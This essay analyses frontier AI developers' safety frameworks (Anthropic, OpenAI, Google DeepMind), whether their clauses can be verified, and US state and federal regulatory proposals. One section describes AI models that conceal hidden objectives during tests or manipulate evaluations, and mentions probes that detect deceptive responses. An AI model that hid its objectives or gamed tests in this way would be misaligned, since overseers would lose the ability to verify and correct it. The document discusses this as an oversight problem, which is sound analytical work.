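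According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

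An outsider therefore has to check whether a sentence is a recommendation or a commitment before looking for a breach. For models that can automate research, for example, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is narrower and includes keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. If Anthropic kept the logs but did not make the argument, it would fall short of its recommendation without breaking a commitment. It does promise to meet the recommendations in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

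### Eight clauses

The table classifies eight clauses from frameworks in force in late 2026. The last two columns are estimates based on each clause's wording and what the companies publish.

| Developer | Clause | Form | Can the public get the facts? | Would assessors with the facts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every 3–6 months | Rule | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect | Rule | Yes | Yes |
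| Anthropic | Count the AI research threshold as met if automation doubles the pace of progress | Hybrid | Partly | Often not |
| Anthropic | "Maintain or improve" existing protections against weapons misuse | Hybrid | Partly | In clear cases |
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" risks of severe harm | Principle | Partly | Often not |
| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Hybrid | Partly | Often not |
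| Google DeepMind | Meet "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks | Hybrid | No | Probably |
| Google DeepMind | Respond proportionately when a model reaches a "tracked capability level" | Principle | Partly | Often not |

Only the first two clauses meet the first two conditions for a checkable standard. Anyone can look up when Anthropic published its Risk Reports (February and August 2026), which give its view of the dangers from its models and the protections against them. Anyone can also compare each version of the policy with the change log, which records five versions between February and July 2026.

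No clause meets the third condition through the framework alone, because nobody outside the company has the final say on what a clause means. Anthropic's policy gives "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises a review by an outside party about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time, but would have no mandate to reject its conclusion.

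### The deadline that Anthropic missed by three days

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained more bright lines. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under that policy and admitted that it had fallen short of the full letter of the requirements in four ways:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy with others it considered better, without amending the policy.
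- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one domain were not designed to show that a sixfold safety margin remained before the model reached a dangerous level.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models more than minimally riskier, and said the extra three days had produced better tests. That may well be true. But because the deadline was precise, the delay was a clear breach, which it would not have been if Anthropic had only promised to test "regularly". Even so, the public learned of the missed deadline only because Anthropic disclosed it.

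Anthropic responded by loosening the text, extending the interval to six months and replacing the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. In its change log, it explained that the three-month interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. The current policy sets no fixed interval for testing each model. In addition to the regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The 30-day deadline is a bright-line rule, but Anthropic's own judgement determines when the period starts.

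Accounting standards moved in the opposite direction because companies and auditors asked an outside standard-setter for detail that would protect them. A developer that writes its own framework needs that protection less, since it already controls the interpretation, and each precise rule gives critics another way to prove a breach. Anthropic gave a different reason, which is that it found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" in a fast-changing field. Both motives lead to the same text, so an outsider can't tell from the wording which one mattered more.

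### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's policy has become more detailed about its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.

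A footnote gives the arithmetic. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February, partly because readers asked what it meant. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from something else, such as a chip shortage, and leave the overall pace of research unchanged, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

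The number has not produced agreement. METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic with unusual access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the footnote's example, that range corresponds to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year, which includes the 81-fold threshold.

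Four judgments followed within a week in November 2026:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.
- Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.
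- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, Anthropic told the SEC that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of its research. But the difference could affect what the policy requires. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The policy is unclear on whether any existing model counts as highly capable when the threshold is met through expected future models.

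The redaction test also depends on judgment. Redactions are significant if they remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to assess the report's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report's redactions are significant. The trust can also request an outside review even if they are not, and it must approve the reviewers. This gives some control to people outside management, though they are still part of Anthropic's governance.

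### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not clearly require. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in response. Evidently, a reviewer can criticise the company's reasoning in public without having the power to overrule it.

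The terms of these reviews vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Anthropic gave METR far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To avoid helping other developers, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

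A reader of that assessment has to trust METR, much as an investor trusts an auditor. Access to the redacted evidence alone would not settle the question, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

### Which safeguards are sufficient?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

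A level of assurance might be that skilled testers get past the safeguards in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Two assessors with the test results could then agree on whether OpenAI had met it, although OpenAI could still choose weak testers. Without such a level, assessors may disagree about whether a one-in-100 failure rate sufficiently minimises the risk.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by using its existing protections as a baseline. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. This promise is more precise than "sufficient" because an expert could test the old and new classifiers against the same attacks and compare the results. However, the public can't run that comparison on Anthropic's internal systems.

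Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, where it also revised one of its February verdicts downwards. No outsider could have discovered from ordinary use of Claude that the classifiers were off for these exchanges. It is also arguable whether this would breach the current clause, because the protections allow exemptions for trusted users, and Anthropic could say that its contractors were trusted.

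*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* bases its Security Level 2+ on the second level of a security scale published by RAND, a research institute, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A security specialist could compare Google's systems with the scale, but only if Google gave them access, since it has good reason not to publish details that would also help thieves.

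The tracked capability levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are vaguer. They apply when risks have become significant but a model has not yet reached the more serious "critical" level. At these levels, the framework calls for assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk. As with "reasonable speed", two assessors could easily disagree about what is proportionate.

### When a rival is less careful

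The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Anyone can see that a rival has released a model, but it is much harder to show that relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would not increase overall risk.

If a rival's unprotected model can already help someone make a weapon, OpenAI could argue that removing its own model's safeguards against this adds almost no risk, because anyone who wants help can get it from the rival. That may be true for one company at one time, but if every developer measures itself against the least careful one, all their safeguards can weaken together.

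Anthropic's policy permits a similar argument but sets procedures for using it. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also considers industry-wide risk high, the report must analyse competitors and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public. A reviewer can check these rules, which are mostly about process, more easily than the underlying claim about risk.

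### Scoring twelve frameworks

The research organisation SaferAI made a broader comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it published a score, quotations from the framework, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

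They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%. The peer ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
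| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The large gap in governance suggests that many developers could improve without new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, which other industries have practised for decades. Analysing risks is harder, and even the best practices in that area scored only 39%.

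Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They concluded that such language makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments, and that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

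The researchers acknowledge that their percentage scores involve judgment, and that they assessed what companies had written, not what they did. A company could therefore score badly and still behave carefully, or the reverse. The benchmark came from a framework that SaferAI's founder had helped to write. Readers can use the published quotations and reasons to dispute individual scores, while most of the frameworks offer less support for disputing the companies' own judgments. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework and the latest version of Google DeepMind's, so its scores do not describe the current texts.

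### Can tests show that something is absent?

Some safety claims would be hard to verify even if they were worded precisely and the company were honest. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is because most tests observe only what a model does. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested will get the same test results as a model with no such objective.

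If 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous skill that they don't hide, and a test misses the skill one time in ten, five of the 50 pass, along with the 950 safe models. Only about 0.5% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 5% before the test. If the 50 instead have a hidden objective that they always conceal, all 1,000 pass, and the share of dangerous models is still 5%.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on capability. For hidden objectives, they also want evidence from inside the model. They cite research in which simple statistical tools, applied to a model's internal activity, detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside assessors usually lack the access to run such tools.

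Seth and Sankarapu concede that access would not remove the difficulty. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a tool that catches 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones would flag about 1,100 of every 100,000 responses, of which only 95–99 would be deceptive. The tool also has to work on forms of deception that its designers did not anticipate.

Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 governance instruments, including laws and voluntary frameworks, seem to assume with the access that independent assessors actually get. They judged that current tools can't close the gap for California's law, and that better access could partly close it for the EU's. These judgements depend on reading a great deal into the laws. A developer may be able to comply with a disclosure law by describing its tests honestly, without proving that its model has no hidden objective.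 Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this distinction and say that they are assessing what can be verified, not what is legally sufficient. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning against treating test results as proof than as an account of what the laws require.

Anthropic gives a similar warning in its policy. It expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

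### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The state's attorney general would have to bring the case, and a court, rather than the company, would decide it. However, a vague framework limits what the court can do. A judge can establish whether a company published a report on time, but will find it harder to rule that the company should have paused if its framework says only that it "may consider" a pause.

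The penalty also may not cover every document that a company calls its framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California and EU law. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's policy likewise leaves some requirements of SB 53 to separate compliance documents. A promise made only in a voluntary document may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53.

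New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law through the courts, which can interpret a framework's wording if a case depends on it.

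Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could obtain facts that the public can't see, such as test dates or periods when classifiers were off. They may struggle with words like "sufficiently", as financial auditors did with imprecise standards, and their opinions would not bind a court.

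The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The European Commission can fine a developer for failing in its duties under the Act, and breaking the framework can be evidence of such a failure, though it is not an offence in itself. The AI Office is the first to judge whether a framework is adequate, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act requires. The AI Office can check more than the public can, because developers may give it information that they would never publish.

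## Should the requirements on frontier AI developers be rules or principles?

American state laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks but leave most of the content to the developers. A government that wants to set the content itself has to decide how specific to be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles, such as a duty to keep the risks from frontier systems at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build the expertise this requires. The requirements would become more rule-like as good practices emerged.

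### How specific should each requirement be?

Schuett and colleagues choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. They ask four questions to find out how specific it should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do the firms' interests match the regulator's aim?

To decide whether legislators, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail, it also helps to ask what each one knows, how quickly it can update its text, whether its interests match the public's, and whether someone above it can supervise it.

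For tests of dangerous capabilities, the case for a principle is stronger than the case for a rule. The science is new, and results depend heavily on how well testers use prompts, tools and further training to draw out a model's best performance. The best technique can differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know most about what works. A law could therefore require "adequate" testing, list the kinds of capability to test, and require outside testers to take part. For now, even voluntary standards would not set out a detailed procedure.

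There is a stronger case for rules than for principles in requiring developers to report information to the government. Officials already know roughly what they need to ask for, and many developers publish standard descriptions of their models. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold information, and they could easily interpret a vague reporting duty narrowly.

### Do the assumptions hold in 2026?

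Schuett and colleagues' proposal depends on seven assumptions. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of the assumptions is in doubt.

1. *The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.* This still holds. METR could not say precisely how much AI progress at Anthropic had sped up, even with the company's internal data.
2. *Many safety practices are new.* This is true of tests for hidden objectives but not of internal audits, which a government could require now.
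3. *Developers are best placed to invent safety practices.* They have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers. But outsiders are at a disadvantage partly because they lack access, which a rule could give them.
4. *Developers' interests differ from the public's.* Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, supports this in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. According to the group, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Schuett and colleagues are unsure which form this favours, since a developer can interpret a principle in its own favour or game a rule.
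5. *Regulators have little expertise or information.* This varies by subject. The US National Security Agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks. But Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had done "no hiring of experts" to review new models, as PYMNTS reported.
6. *Regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.* This is the least secure assumption. An examiner can notice that a developer skipped an obvious technique without knowing what the ideal test would be. To decide whether the testing was good enough, though, the examiner needs some idea of what "enough" means, which is also what a rule-writer needs.
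7. *Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* The largest can. In June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models under government pressure, although it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The assumptions hold best for deciding whether a model is safe enough. They hold less well for reporting, record-keeping and outside access, where a government could write rules now. The main danger in the proposal is that a principle can take effect years before its regulator is competent to apply it. The FSA had the power to decide whether Northern Rock's funding was adequate, but its supervisors hardly examined that funding.

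### A minimum that the government sets

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a "rules-based and enforceable" federal system, and objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The system proposed in its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

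Each developer's framework would have to cover five areas of risk: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. In it, the developer would have to explain how it tests for each risk, why those tests are sufficient, what results would trigger safeguards, and when it would notify the government. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them periodically.

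Examiners would check compliance and adequacy separately. For example, a developer that promises to test its models once a year and does so has complied with its framework, but the framework is inadequate if the federal minimum is a test every six months.

The government would do all the checking at first. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, it could accredit them to check compliance in three phases:

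| Phase | Who examines each area of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
| Two | The government and a verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | A verifier that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

The government would always judge adequacy itself and carry out some of the compliance examinations. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. This addresses a familiar weakness of financial auditing, which is that the client chooses and pays its auditor.

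The plan combines rules and principles, although it is labelled "rules-based". It has precise rules for which developers it covers and for some deadlines, such as four business days to report a major change in how far AI automates their research. But regulators would still have to decide whether tests are "sufficient" and whether human oversight of automated research is "meaningful". The plan differs from the proposal by Schuett and colleagues mainly in its binding federal minimum, which they think regulators are not yet ready to write in detail.

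A regulator without enough expertise could set a bad minimum standard. ARI replies that the regulator would draw on developers' practices, government testing and independent research. It could also start with measures that some developers already use. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored well above any actual framework.

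The minimum could also become too rigid, because the regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety did not fall. A regulator that wanted to require better but less frequent tests, as Anthropic did when it lengthened its testing interval, would first have to judge whether the change would keep the public at least as safe. ARI wants the restriction so that developers can't backslide on their safety commitments.

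Developers might also keep quiet about better safeguards, since the regulator could make any measure compulsory once a developer had shown that it works. But the developer's rivals would then have to adopt the measure too, so a careful company would no longer bear the cost alone. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

### Making the developer argue that its model is safe

A regulator could instead require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries such as carmaking have since adopted them. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring one before a developer deploys a new frontier system.

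A developer might claim, for example, that its model would not help a novice make a biological weapon. It could support this with an experiment in which novices who used the model did no better at a harmless laboratory task than novices who used a search engine. It would also have to argue that the task is similar enough to making a weapon, and that the novices got the best possible help from the model. A reviewer could accept the results but reject either argument. The developer, which knows the model best, has to supply the facts and the reasoning, and the reviewer has to look for weak points.

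Critics worry about "paper safety", in which a company decides to release a product and then writes a document to justify the decision. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case begins when engineers start designing a system and continues until it is retired, so it includes collecting evidence throughout.

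They accept that much work on safety cases for frontier AI falls short of this because it focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, but they also rely on safety decisions made throughout its design. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to explain what it did during training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

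Another disagreement is whether regulators should turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues oppose this because a safety case should fit a particular system and change as the system changes. But if every developer argues in its own way, outsiders will struggle to compare the arguments. A regulator could set requirements for some of the evidence, such as the minimum number of novices in an experiment, and leave the rest of the argument to the developer.

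Safety cases don't solve the problem of hidden objectives, because an argument based on behavioural tests can't rule out objectives that those tests can't detect. The regulator would still have to decide whether a developer that can't make its safety case must delay the release.

### Discretion without published criteria

The US government began to influence model releases in 2026 without publishing rules or principles for its decisions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The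 order ruled out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in July. The government completed its framework for voluntary access in August but did not publish it.

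Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. A developer that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request. Conner fears that a president could favour political allies, for instance by giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election. Critics on the right have similar concerns. Adam Thierer warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" in the libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

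The term "de facto" matters because the order did not create a legal duty to obtain permission. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from Congress. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, calls the order useful scaffolding but argues that the government should have made it mandatory.

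The government has good reasons for some secrecy and speed. Publishing detailed cyber tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the grounds for restricting a model, the time limit for a decision and how to appeal.

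Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike. Companies also have unequal information. According to Techdirt, the White House gave staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies an overview of the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the White House largely left out open-source developers. A freedom-of-information lawsuit produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The government later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

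The arrangement is therefore poor evidence against principles-based regulation. The FSA published its Principles, and a firm could challenge a fine before an independent tribunal. The arrangement does show that the public can be just as unable to check a decision when the government has the final say as when the developer does. Technical skill does not guarantee independence either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked staff at the federal AI testing centre to report to it informally.

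ARI would let senior officials order a dangerous model stopped immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Deciding whether harm is "severe" or "imminent" would still require judgment, but the developer could dispute that decision before a judge.

### One requirement in three forms

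A law could require developers to test for dangerous biological capabilities before releasing a model in any of three forms. The wording and numbers here are only illustrations:

| | Principle | Rule | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Test the model adequately before release. | Run the regulator's 200-question test. If the model answers over 60% correctly, do not release it without approved safeguards. | Test adequately and justify the release in a safety case. At a minimum, run the regulator's test and give an accredited outside tester the same access for two weeks. If the two scores differ by over 10 points, wait for the regulator's decision. |
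| How to comply in letter only | Run weak tests and write a long report calling them adequate. | Use a method that produces a low score. | Give the tester access but no useful help, so that both scores are low. |
| What an auditor would need | Test records, access to the model, and knowledge of better methods | The questions, the answers, and proof that the developer released the version it tested | The same records and proof, the outside tester's results, and the safety case |
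| Who decides a dispute | The regulator, then a court | The regulator, then a court, mostly on questions of fact | The regulator, then a court, while the release waits |

A model might score 55% when it has to answer immediately, but 70% when it can reason at length and use a search tool. The developer can report 55% and release the model without the safeguards, because the rule does not specify a test method. Specifying a method would close this gap until someone discovered a better technique.

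Under the principle, an auditor could object that 55% did not show what the model can do. The developer might reply that its method was normal for the industry, and the auditor would have to prove that a better method was available. Financial auditors in this position often conceded.

Under the hybrid, if an outside tester scored 70%, the 15-point difference from the developer's score would trigger a review. The auditor would not have to know the ideal method in advance. But if the developer's staff withheld their knowledge of the model and the tester reached only 60%, the five-point difference would not trigger a review. The regulator would have another chance to catch this when examining the safety case, by asking how the developer knows that nobody could get a higher score.

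The hybrid is the easiest of the three to check for real compliance, but also the most burdensome. It delays each release by up to two weeks, and any dispute adds to the delay, so the regulator would need a deadline too. Developers might also treat the minimum as all the law requires. Legislators could prevent this by stating that the minimum is not a safe harbour, as the FSA's handbook did for its detailed rules.

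The table assumes that a law imposes the requirement. In a voluntary framework, the developer would normally decide disputes itself.

### Where accounting and finance are poor guides

Thousands of companies follow the same accounting standards, but only about a dozen developers have frontier safety frameworks. In the earlier cost example, a rule had to cover 400 cases before it became cheaper than a principle. If twelve developers each released four models a year, and each release counted as one case, reaching 400 would take more than eight years. A detailed test would be out of date long before then. The American lease tests lasted over forty years, whereas Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026.

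Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator can get to know each one well, which the FSA could never do with most of the firms it supervised. But the regulator will also depend on these few companies for information and often for staff, so they may find it easier to influence how it interprets a principle.

Accounting also has a long-established profession of auditors, with shared training and decades of past decisions. ARI notes that there is not yet an independent private market for checking AI developers. Australian nursing-home inspectors agreed closely when applying broad principles, but they worked in teams and discussed what each principle meant. AI assessors might agree much less until they have similar experience. Precise rules would help only partly, because assessors would still have to judge whether a test brought out a model's real abilities.

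The greatest difference is what happens when a standard fails. After an accounting fraud, a company can correct its figures, and courts can make those responsible pay investors some compensation. A fine can't undo a catastrophe, and a developer can't recall a model once it has published the files that let anyone run it. Most of the evidence on enforcing principles concerns penalties for past conduct, so it is little help in judging how well a regulator could use a principle to stop a release. The objection about fair notice is also weaker when the regulator stops a release, because making a developer wait while the regulator settles what "adequate" means is less harsh than fining it for guessing wrong. The delay can still be costly in a competitive market.

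Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect, because regulators try to prevent accidents. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order from the one Schuett and colleagues propose for AI. It began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. An important difference, according to Schuett and colleagues, is that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the US military developed the technology first, while most expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies.
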